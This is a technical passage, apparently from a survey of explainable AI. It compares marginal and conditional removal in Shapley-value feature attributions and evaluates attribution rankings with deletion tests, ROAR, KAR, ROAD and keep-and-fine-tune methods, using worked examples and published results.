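Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal by distinguishing a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. A person's real income may be related to their age, but changing the income entered into the model doesn't change the age entered. The entered numbers are the only causes of the output, so we can work out the effect of changing them without knowing how real income and age affect each other.

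Janzing and colleagues write this with the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality that distinguishes setting a value from observing it. If Y is the model's output, then

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the formula for marginal removal. Conditional removal instead describes what we would expect after observing the known values, which also give information about the absent ones, so a feature the model doesn't use can get a nonzero score. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model outputs x₁ and doesn't use x₂, but the two are always equal. When both are 1, each gets a score of 1/4.

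This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives nothing to a player who never contributes. The axiom applies to the game, and in this game x₂ does contribute, because knowing it alone raises the expected output. A feature absent from the model's formula can therefore still get a nonzero score.

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an easier approximation, is the right way to remove a feature. They warn other researchers against changes meant to improve it.

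Janzing and colleagues also defend marginal removal against the objection that it gives different scores to equivalent features. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input. If the first is 2 in 90% of the data and the second in only 10%, their scores are 0.1 and 0.9. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* considers this a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the features identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average. This is reasonable if the user wants a comparison with the average, but the scores are then a poor guide to the formula's coefficients.

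### The case for respecting dependence

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accept the definition by conditional expectation and try to compute it more accurately. They argue that real features are rarely independent, and that KernelSHAP can give very wrong explanations when they are not. In a simulation with ten features and skewed, heavy-tailed data, KernelSHAP's average error was 1.182, and the best of their methods reduced it to 0.199.

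Their mortgage example shows that the choice between conditional and marginal removal can reverse an explanation. They trained a model to predict default from 28 summaries of customers' account activity. The two rules gave similar scores for features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different scores for some strongly correlated features. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under conditional removal lowered it most under marginal removal. Nobody knows the true scores for this customer, so the example can't show which explanation is right.

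The error figures also don't show whether users need the conditional or the marginal value, because each study measured error against only one of them. Aas and colleagues measured errors from the exact conditional values, so a marginal method had to do badly. Janzing and colleagues found marginal removal more accurate in their own tests on linear models, but they took the true score to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal value.

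Frye and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by deciding in advance which features should come first. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest scores. Marginal removal gave wrong explanations for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal had a much lower error rate.

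This happened because mixing values from different rows broke the correlations and created new outliers, so the model flagged points as outliers even when the five odd features were absent. This is good evidence against marginal removal for models that detect broken correlations, but weaker evidence against it for other models. Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional distributions because they had designed the data themselves.

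They also compared two neural networks for predicting income that agreed on 98.5% of census records, although one made no direct use of sex. Marginal removal gave sex an overall score of zero in that network, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks. The zero is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the network uses the sex column directly, but checking whether predictions still follow sex through other columns would require the conditional scores or a direct comparison of predictions for men and women.

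### Estimating conditional averages

Conditional removal needs rows that match the input on the known features, and often there are none. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes the extreme case, where every value in the input is unique in the data. If no other applicant has exactly the same income, debt or account balance, any one of these values identifies the applicant, so whichever feature comes first in an ordering is credited with the whole gap between the prediction and the average. All the features then get equal scores, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset is enough to cause this.

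The usual remedy is to accept rows that match approximately, but the analyst must then decide how close a match has to be. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on a diabetes dataset. The two tolerances gave different scores, and there was no clear way to choose between them. The linear model in this test used only three of its ten features, yet conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

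Aas and colleagues tried several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. One assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. Another gives each training row a weight that falls with its distance from the input, much as LIME's kernel does, and so needs a width. In the ten-feature simulation, their methods had errors ranging from 0.199 to 0.526, all lower than KernelSHAP's. Two analysts who both choose conditional removal can therefore still report different scores if they use different estimation methods.

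For larger datasets, Frye and colleagues train a second model that either generates plausible values for the absent features or predicts the average output directly from the known ones. The explanation then depends on how well the second model has learned the data, so the user has to check that too.

Aas and colleagues also propose grouping correlated features and reporting one score for each group. In the small model, D and E together score 2.5 under both marginal and conditional removal, so grouping them removes the disagreement. The two methods agree exactly only because D and E are independent of the other features and the model adds 5D separately.

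### The model or the data

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal for questions about a model and conditional removal for questions about the data, as in their loan and gene examples. A simpler example of theirs shows the effect of partial correlation. The model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all three equal 1 in the input. Marginal removal gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and the data are normally distributed, the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the last two scores both approach 2.5, even though the features' coefficients are 2 and 3.

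A result from Frye and colleagues supports this division of labour. If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, f(S) under conditional removal is the true probability given the known features. The scores then describe the data and would be the same for any other perfect model. To test this, they trained a random forest on ten yes/no answers about other drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. They also trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional scores for the original forest.

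For questions about the data, researchers can change the model instead of the removal rule. Chen and colleagues replaced their gene model with an elastic net, a linear model that tends to share weight among correlated features, and explained it by marginal removal. Related genes then shared the credit because the model had spread its weight across them.

Conditional scores have another drawback for questions about the model, because they depend on which unused columns the analyst includes. D scores 2.5 without the column E, 1.25 with one copy of D, and 0.25 with nine copies, although the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their health data, where including body mass index, which the model did not use, made the other features relatively less important.

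*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another rule, which accounts for how the features cause one another. If E causes D, then setting E to 1 also sets D to 1, and E shares the credit. If D causes E, or something else causes both, setting E doesn't change D, and E scores 0. This rule distinguishes cases that conditional removal treats alike, but the user has to know the causal structure, which the data alone may not reveal.

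Researchers have not agreed on a single rule. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

### Kumar and colleagues' objection

Kumar and colleagues doubt that either rule makes Shapley values a suitable measure of feature importance. Marginal removal depends on the model's outputs for inputs that may be impossible, and conditional removal can credit features that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues write that Kumar's group sees the existence of two approaches as an irreconcilable problem, but they themselves hold that each is meaningful in its proper context.

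Choosing the rule to suit the question answers part of this objection, because it explains why D and E can deserve different scores in two reports. But each rule still has problems even when it suits the question. For example, a bank that uses marginal removal to explain its model to an applicant may still base the scores partly on applicants who couldn't exist.

Kumar and colleagues also compare Shapley-based explanations with established accounts of what people expect from an explanation, and conclude that the Shapley game doesn't suit the uses proposed for it. They advise against using the scores except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. A linear model with independent features, unlike most black boxes, seems to be one such setting, because the two removal rules agree and each score is the feature's coefficient times its difference from the mean.

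### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise an objection that applies even when features are independent and both removal rules agree. They look for sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning the output cannot change as long as those features keep their values. A set is irreducible if dropping any feature from it breaks the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise.

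In their first example, a model has three yes/no features. It outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1, and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, the output is 0. The values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee this, so x₃ is irrelevant. But if all eight possible inputs are equally likely, the SHAP values are −1/4 for x₁, −3/8 for x₂ and +1/8 for x₃. The irrelevant feature gets credit because x₃ = 1 raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4 when the other features are unknown.

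The order can also be wrong by their definition. In a second example, with four features, the output is always 1 if x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1 unless exactly one of the other three features differs from its value in the input they explain. That input has x₁ = 0 and an output of 1. The other three features guarantee the output, so x₁ is irrelevant, yet it has the largest score in absolute size:

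| Feature | In an irreducible guaranteeing set? | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | No | −0.172 |
| x₂, x₃ and x₄ (each) | Yes | +0.120 |

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. Their counts imply that this happened in at most about 10% of all combinations of function and input. They also trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes/no features, where 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs had a misranked feature, depending on the dataset. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such failures occur in yes/no functions with any number of features, but does not establish which kinds of function are most prone to them.

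These results are correct, but how damaging they are depends on whether SHAP should measure relevance in this sense. In the second example, x₁ = 1 would have guaranteed an output of 1 by itself. The score for x₁ is negative because the input lacks this guarantee. That is a fair measure of how x₁ = 0 changes the expected output, but a poor measure of whether x₁ settles the prediction. A user who reads a SHAP ranking as a list of the features that settled the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

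The definition of relevance, which was meant to judge the dispute over removal, depends on the same disputed choice of which inputs count as possible. Huang and Marques-Silva allow every combination of values, so the only irreducible set that guarantees the small model's output of 17 is A, B, C and D, and E is irrelevant. If we allow only inputs that occur in the data, E's value guarantees D's, so A, B, C and E also form an irreducible set and E becomes relevant.

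Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different score, based on how often a feature appears in irreducible sets, with more weight given to smaller sets. Irrelevant features always score 0. We could also keep the Shapley formula but give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the first example, x₁ and x₂ would then get 1/2 each, and x₃ would get 0.

Both repairs discard information about how large each feature's effect is. In the small model, A, B, C and D would all tie, although the product adds 12 and D adds 5. The repairs can also be slow to compute, because the number of irreducible sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a class of Boolean circuits for which exact SHAP values are quick to compute but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Therefore, unless P = NP, no score that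 is zero for exactly the irrelevant features can be computed in polynomial time for all of these circuits. For a single decision tree, however, relevance can be decided efficiently, so a user can check whether a highly ranked feature belongs to any guaranteeing set.

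## How ROAR tests a feature ranking by retraining

Formal definitions of relevance are hard to check for a large neural network, so researchers usually compare attribution methods by removing the features each method ranks highest and measuring how much performance drops. The simplest version, the deletion test, runs the original model on the modified inputs. ROAR trains new models on them, which fixes one problem with the deletion test but changes what the test measures.

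### The deletion test

A deletion test removes the features of an input in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and records the original model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used this test to compare heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over an image. They overwrote patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values until they had replaced 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. Their score is the average drop in the output f:

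AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ]

Here x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k removals, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L, the total number of removals. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve. Samek and colleagues averaged AOPC over 5,040 images from each dataset and compared each method with a random order of patches.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) plots the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed and uses the area under the curve as the score, so lower is better. It also uses an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blurred copy of the image in order of importance. In this test, a faster rise in probability is better.

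In the small model f = 12ABC + 5D, with absent features set to 0, SHAP ranks D first with a score of 5, ahead of A, B and C with 4 each. Removing D and then A lowers the output from 17 to 12 and then to 0, while removing A and then D lowers it from 17 to 5 and then to 0. Over all five removals, the AOPC is 12.2 if we start with D and 13.3 if we start with A. The deletion test therefore gives a better score to a ranking that differs from SHAP's, although the SHAP scores are exact. This happens because the test favors removing features that lower the output a lot while the others are still present, whereas a Shapley value averages over many combinations of the others.

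### Distribution shift

The main flaw of the deletion test is distribution shift. The model was trained on intact inputs, but the test runs it on damaged ones. The output may fall because an important feature is gone or just because the input is unlike the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues note that in the insertion test, the classifier may label an image a balloon if the first pixels to appear on a plain canvas happen to form an oval. Blurring avoids such sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so Petsiuk and colleagues used constant values for deletion.

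The small model has the same problem if we again add 100(D − E), which doesn't change its outputs on the data. If a deletion test then sets D to 0 and leaves E at 1, the output drops by 105, from 17 to −88. The added term causes 100 of that drop, and it affects the output only for combinations of D and E that never occur in the data.

In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network had never learned to use it in that form. About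 63 of the 76 points it lost are therefore little evidence of which pixels mattered.

### The protocol

ROAR has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image, based on a network that is already trained.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, up to a chosen share, with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train new networks on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
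4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy of networks trained after random removal of the same share of pixels.

The ranking passes the test at a given share if

accuracy after removal by rank < accuracy after random removal.

Lower accuracy means a better ranking, because it shows that the removed pixels held information the new networks couldn't recover from the rest.

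Retraining matters because no replacement value is uninformative in itself. A grey pixel, for example, could be part of a road or an elephant. A network trained on images with many grey replacements can learn that grey is not evidence for any category. ROAR also alters the training and test images in the same way, so the new network isn't tested on a kind of damage that was missing from its training data.

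Hooker and colleagues also used a Sobel filter as a control. This standard edge detector ranks pixels by how sharply the image changes around them, without using the network. If an attribution method does no better than the filter, there is no evidence that the method captures anything about the network.

### A test with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They compared the true order of importance, a random order and the true order reversed. The reversed order removes the 12 uninformative features first, so they expected no loss of accuracy until 75% of the features were removed. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy well before that point, which made the worst possible ranking look informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the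 informative features.

This result favours ROAR if importance means information about the label, but less clearly if it means what the original model uses. All 16 features shared a source of noise, so a linear model could use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel noise in the other 4. Removing those 12 hurt the original model partly because it relied on them, whereas a retrained model could cancel the noise with the features it had left.

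### The experiment on photographs

The main experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 50 layers, and these datasets:

| Dataset | Subject | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects and animals | 1.28 million | 50,000 |
| Food 101 | Dishes | 75,750 | 25,250 |
| Birdsnap | Bird species | 47,386 | 2,443 |

Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting, so that the result would not depend on one lucky or unlucky run. Their full results cover twelve attribution methods and the two controls, each tested both by removing the top-ranked pixels and by keeping them. This required training 2,100 networks, which few groups have the computing power to do. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), a smaller comparison, needed 120 training runs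 and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

Neither LIME nor SHAP was among the twelve methods. Hooker and colleagues chose methods that had open-source code and were easy to apply to ResNet-50. LIME would also have been very slow, since ROAR needs a ranking for every training image. At the ten minutes per image that Ribeiro and colleagues reported for the Inception network, ImageNet's training set would take about 24 years. Later work has applied retraining tests to both methods, usually on smaller datasets.

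The twelve methods all start from one of three base methods:

- Gradients measure how fast the network's output changes as each pixel changes.
- Guided Backprop computes something similar but discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at 25 points on a path from a black image to the photograph, and multiplies the result by the change in each pixel.

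Each of the other nine makes 15 copies of the photograph with random noise added, applies a base method to each copy and combines the resulting scores. SmoothGrad averages the scores, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

### Results

The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy after the top 90% of pixels were removed. The methods in the last two rows start from plain gradients.

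| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

All three base methods did worse than both random removal and the edge filter. On Birdsnap, a network retrained without the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest still identified 60% of the birds, compared with 38% when the same share was removed at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random removal.

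Hooker and colleagues state that random removal did more damage than the base methods at every share of pixels they tested, but their results contain an exception. When they removed 10% of the pixels, Guided Backprop lowered accuracy slightly more than random removal on all three datasets, with accuracies of 72.29% against 72.65% on ImageNet, 80.06% against 80.66% on Food 101 and 58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap. This advantage disappeared at 30%. SmoothGrad applied to Guided Backprop beat random removal at both 10% and 30% on all three datasets, although Hooker and colleagues write in their abstract that only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared outperformed it. The base methods clearly fail at high removal rates, but the results don't support the claim that they always fail.

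The sign of the scores partly explains this. If we rank pixels from the most positive to the most negative, the pixels that count most strongly against the predicted class come last, so they remain even after 90% removal. Squaring the scores moves these pixels to the top. In the 2018 version of the experiment, squaring alone lowered the accuracy for plain gradients by 5.45 points at 90% removal. Squaring and averaging over noisy copies lowered it by 56.97 points, while averaging alone didn't help. Hooker and colleagues left open why the combined effect was so large. Later critics have suggested that ROAR favours blurry rankings whether or not they are accurate.

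### Keeping the top pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues tried the reverse experiment, which they call KAR (Keep And Retrain). It keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so a good ranking should give high accuracy. In the 2018 version, the best and worst methods were only 7.08 points apart when 10% of the pixels remained, compared with 59.6 points for ROAR at 90% removal. They concluded that KAR is an easier test and a poor way to tell methods apart.

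But the two tests can also disagree about which methods are good. Keeping the top 10% of pixels and removing the top 90% both leave a tenth of the image, from opposite ends of the ranking. The final ImageNet results, again in per cent, allow a direct comparison:

| Ranking | Only the top tenth left | Only the bottom tenth left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Gradients | 67.63 | 66.75 |
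| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 |

Guided Backprop has the best result in the left column and the worst in the right one. Networks retrained on its top tenth or its bottom tenth of pixels reach almost the same accuracy, so the ranking barely separates useful pixels from useless ones, at least for a network that can learn from either set. SmoothGrad-Squared separates them sharply, since its bottom tenth is nearly useless, but its top tenth is no better than a random tenth. It is therefore good at finding pixels that are necessary for accurate classification, but not at picking a small set that is enough by itself.

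### ROAR on the small model

The small model shows why these results can differ. We use f = 12ABC + 5D as the label and measure squared error instead of accuracy, so a higher error means a better ranking. We remove the same features from every row, as *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does when it applies ROAR to tables, and assume that each retrained model makes the best possible predictions from the remaining features.

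A model with all five features predicts the label perfectly. A model with none can only predict the average label, 4, so its error is the label's variance, 22. Of this variance, 12ABC accounts for 15.75 and 5D for 6.25.

If we remove A, the best prediction is 6BC + 5D, because A is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This prediction is exact unless B and C are both 1. In that quarter of the data it is off by 6, so the average squared error is 36/4 = 9.

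If we remove D, the error is 0, because the new model learns 12ABC + 5E instead. If we remove both D and E, the new model has to predict 2.5 for a term that is either 0 or 5, so the error is 2.5² = 6.25.

A deletion test gives a different result for D. If we replace D with its mean of 0.5 and keep the original formula, the formula adds 2.5 where it should add 0 or 5. The squared error is 6.25 even though E is still in the data, because the original model doesn't use E.

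The general rule for a model that predicts as well as possible is

error after removal = average variance of the label, given the remaining features.

The original model affects the result only through the ranking, which determines which features to remove. ROAR then measures how much information about the label is left in the data. Real networks don't make the best possible predictions, so the result also depends on how well the new networks learn.

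### Why a correct ranking can do worse than random

The table compares whole rankings by showing the retrained model's error after each removal. The first row gives the average error over all possible sets of removed features.

| Order of removal | One removed | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, on average | 5.4 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 9 | 13.5 | 15.75 | 15.75 |
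| D, A, B, C, E | 0 | 9 | 13.5 | 15.75 |
| D, E, A, B, C | 0 | 6.25 | 15.25 | 19.75 |

The order D, A, B, C, E follows the global SHAP scores for this model with zeros as the baseline. It correctly puts E last, since the model doesn't use E, but it does worse than random removal at every step. Because E is removed last, the retrained model can always use it in place of D, whereas a random order often removes both.

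Gradients do worse than random removal on photographs, but this doesn't prove that they misdescribe the network. Photographs contain a lot of redundant information, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and an object often has several recognisable parts. A ranking may therefore identify pixels that the network uses and still leave enough of the image for a new network to learn from. A passing result is easier to interpret, because a retrained network can only do badly if the remaining pixels are hard to learn from.

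Removing A raises the error more than removing D, but D is the better feature to keep. The error is 15.75 if we keep only D and 19.75 if we keep only A, because A helps little in predicting the label unless B and C are also known.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR can give misleading results for models that ignore some of their redundant inputs. For a decision stump, a tree with a single split, a random ranking can seem better than the best possible one. They propose ranking the features again after each retraining. In the small model, retraining without D makes the model rely on E, so the second ranking would put E first. The resulting order, D, E, A, B, C, beats random removal from the third step on. Re-ranking needs new explanations at every step, which required too much computation for their experiment. They argue that deep networks don't need it because all the features can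 contribute to a prediction.

A reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper described a case that casts doubt on this argument. Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits only by a telltale mark in the corner of each image. A faithful explanation would highlight the corner. After ROAR removes the corner, new networks can learn to use the digits instead, so accuracy may hardly fall. An explanation that also highlighted the digits would get a better ROAR score, even though the original network ignored them. The reviewer concluded that ROAR doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to the original model, and asked for a clearer statement of what it measures.

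Sarpong and Commey nevertheless count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because it controls for distribution shift. This is an advantage over the deletion test, but ROAR achieves it by replacing the model under study with a retrained one. Analysts can use ROAR directly to find which pixels contain information about the label. If they want to know what a particular network relies on, they have to allow for the possibility that the retrained model uses other pixels in place of the removed ones.

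Testing the same ranking with and without retraining can help detect features that have substitutes. Removing D worsens the original small model's score by 6.25 but doesn't affect the retrained model's, as we would expect if D had a substitute. However, distribution shift can also produce this pattern. On ImageNet, the gap between the original network and the retrained ones after random pixel removal doesn't show how much of the original network's drop in performance came from relying on the missing pixels and how much from the unfamiliar grey pixels that replaced them.

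## What distorts a ROAR score

An accurate ranking can fail ROAR because of redundant features or because of how the test removes pixels. The removal method can leave clues to the label in the altered images, which raises the retrained network's accuracy. It can also lower accuracy for rankings that contain little information about the model.

### Masks that reveal the class

ROAR removes different pixels from each image, so the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) can contain information about the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls this class information leakage. In its example, a network is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, so ROAR greys it out. A new network trained on the altered images can then use the position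 of the grey patch to find the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a bad score.

The leak can be complete in the small model. With absent features set to 0, the SHAP score of D is 5 in rows where D is 1, and 0 in all other rows. Suppose we delete column E, then replace D with its mean of 0.5 wherever its score is positive. D is then 0.5 exactly where it used to be 1, so a retrained model can recover all of D's original values and has an error of 0. Removing D from every row would have given an error of 6.25.

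Rong and colleagues analyse the leak using mutual information, written I(U; V), which measures how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about V. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side is all the class information in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information the image adds once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask alone. The third is the class information the mask adds once the altered image is known. If the removed pixels are easy to spot, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask counts toward the left-hand side.

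To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Some networks received only the masks, with no colours from the photographs. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, they reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full photographs. A second experiment tested how easily a network could identify the changed pixels. When every removed pixel had the same average colour, as in ROAR, the network made almost no mistakes.

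### ROAD: hiding the mask

Rong and colleagues make the mask harder to detect with a method they call Noisy Linear Imputation, which fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by how exactly they fit the formula. The network used to detect altered pixels made many more mistakes with this filling than with a constant colour.

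The new filling also made the results more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with two tests, one that removed the highest-scoring pixels first and one that removed the lowest-scoring first. With the average colour as the filling, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.01). With Noisy Linear Imputation, the rank correlation rose to 0.61.

Leakage helps to explain the earlier disagreement, because it raises accuracy in both tests. High accuracy counts against a method when the top pixels are removed, but in its favour when they are kept. Of the four rankings based on Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version had the masks that revealed the class best. It came last when the top pixels were removed and first when they were kept. With the new filling, it came first in both tests.

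Retraining also made less difference with the new filling. The rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the top pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the bottom pixels were removed first. With the average colour, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining step and called the resulting test ROAD (RemOve And Debias). On one graphics card, evaluating Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. Tests on more than 1,000 networks trained on images from Food 101 supported the same conclusions.

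With a correlation of 0.61, the two removal orders still disagree a fair amount. Rong and colleagues suggest some of this disagreement may reflect a real difference, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Agreement also doesn't prove the rankings are right, because both orders could share a bias. The eight methods were all versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop, so the case for skipping retraining may not apply to LIME or SHAP.

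The filling relies on neighbouring pixels in photographs being similar. In CIFAR-10, directly neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so the average of a missing pixel's neighbours is a good guess at its value. The method doesn't suit tables or text, because the columns of a loan table have no comparable neighbours and averaging the words on either side of a gap is meaningless.

### Features with negative scores

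ROAR removes features with strongly negative attributions last, even though they often contain a lot of information about the label. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the sign issue and show that removal can make such features more informative than before.

Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 100 photographs of ducks and 100 of gulls, with water in 90 of the duck photographs and 30 of the gull photographs. A network treats water as evidence for a duck, so water gets positive scores in duck photographs and negative scores in gull photographs. ROAR then removes the water from the duck photographs and leaves it in the gull photographs. Before the removal, only 30 of the 120 photographs with water showed a gull. Afterwards, the only photographs with water are those 30, so a new network can use water as perfect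 evidence for a gull.

Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result, using an approximation and assuming that the shared feature is more common than the class. Hiding the mask would not solve the problem, because the new network learns from the pixels that remain.

A feature can get a negative score for a class even when it raises the network's raw score for that class. Classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so raising one class's raw score lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose the only classes are gull and duck, and both have a raw score of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. If a patch of water adds 1 to the score for gull and 2 to the score for duck, the probability of gull falls to 0.27, and the patch gets a negative attribution for gull.

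The simplest fix, which Cai and colleagues call |ROAR|, is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. In one example using Integrated Gradients with 90% of features removed, |ROAR| gave accuracy about 6% below that of random removal, while ordinary ROAR gave accuracy above it. But |ROAR| can still give a good ranking a poor result if the model ignores redundant features, because those features get scores near zero and stay in the data.

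### Keeping the top features

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, a test that Hooker and colleagues called KAR. A good explanation then only has to rank highly a set of features that is enough for the task, not every feature that could help. In the small model, the order D, A, B, C, E did worse than random under ROAR because E could replace D. The same order does well under KAR because a model can predict the label perfectly from D, A, B and C.

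This test requires full retraining, so it takes as much computation as ROAR. Cai and colleagues therefore also propose keep-and-fine-tune (KAFT), which trains the explained model a little further on altered versions of 20% of the training images. The fastest version, KAFT-C, uses 10% of the images and updates only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual passes through it, KAFT-C is about 100 times faster than full keep-and-retrain. Their KAFT-C runs always made 10 passes, while full training took from 30 to 300 depending on the model, so the speedup would range from about 30 times to about 300.

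Cai and colleagues compared three gradient-based methods by retraining networks on a tenth of the pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and STL10 contains photographs that are larger than those in CIFAR-10. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent:

| Ranking | MNIST, top tenth left | MNIST, bottom tenth left | CIFAR-10, top tenth left | CIFAR-10, bottom tenth left | STL10, top tenth left | STL10, bottom tenth left |
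|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Gradients | 94.4 | 88.9 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 97.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 62.7 | 65.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.0 | 97.0 | 83.9 | 79.5 | 72.0 | 60.7 |

All three methods fail ROAR on every dataset, because their bottom tenth gives higher accuracy than a random tenth. They all pass the keep test, though plain gradients barely pass on STL10. Integrated Gradients has the best keep score on each dataset.

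The keep test can be too generous, however. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's keep score almost matches that of Integrated Gradients, yet the pixels SmoothGrad ranks in the bottom tenth are slightly more useful to a new network than those in its top tenth. The keep score alone is not enough to show that the ranking fails to separate useful pixels from useless ones. Mask leakage may contribute, because it raises keep scores and this test again fills the removed pixels with a fixed value. Cai and colleagues defend the fixed value by arguing that many attribution methods define absence by a fixed baseline, so filling the pixels with something else would test a different question.

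To check both ends of the ranking, Cai and colleagues pair KAFT-C with a removal test that also updates only the last layer and ranks features by size. They report the area between the two accuracy curves, which is large when the top features are useful and the rest are not. One weakness of this pairing is that none of the three methods beat random in the removal half of the test on CIFAR-10 at 90% removal.

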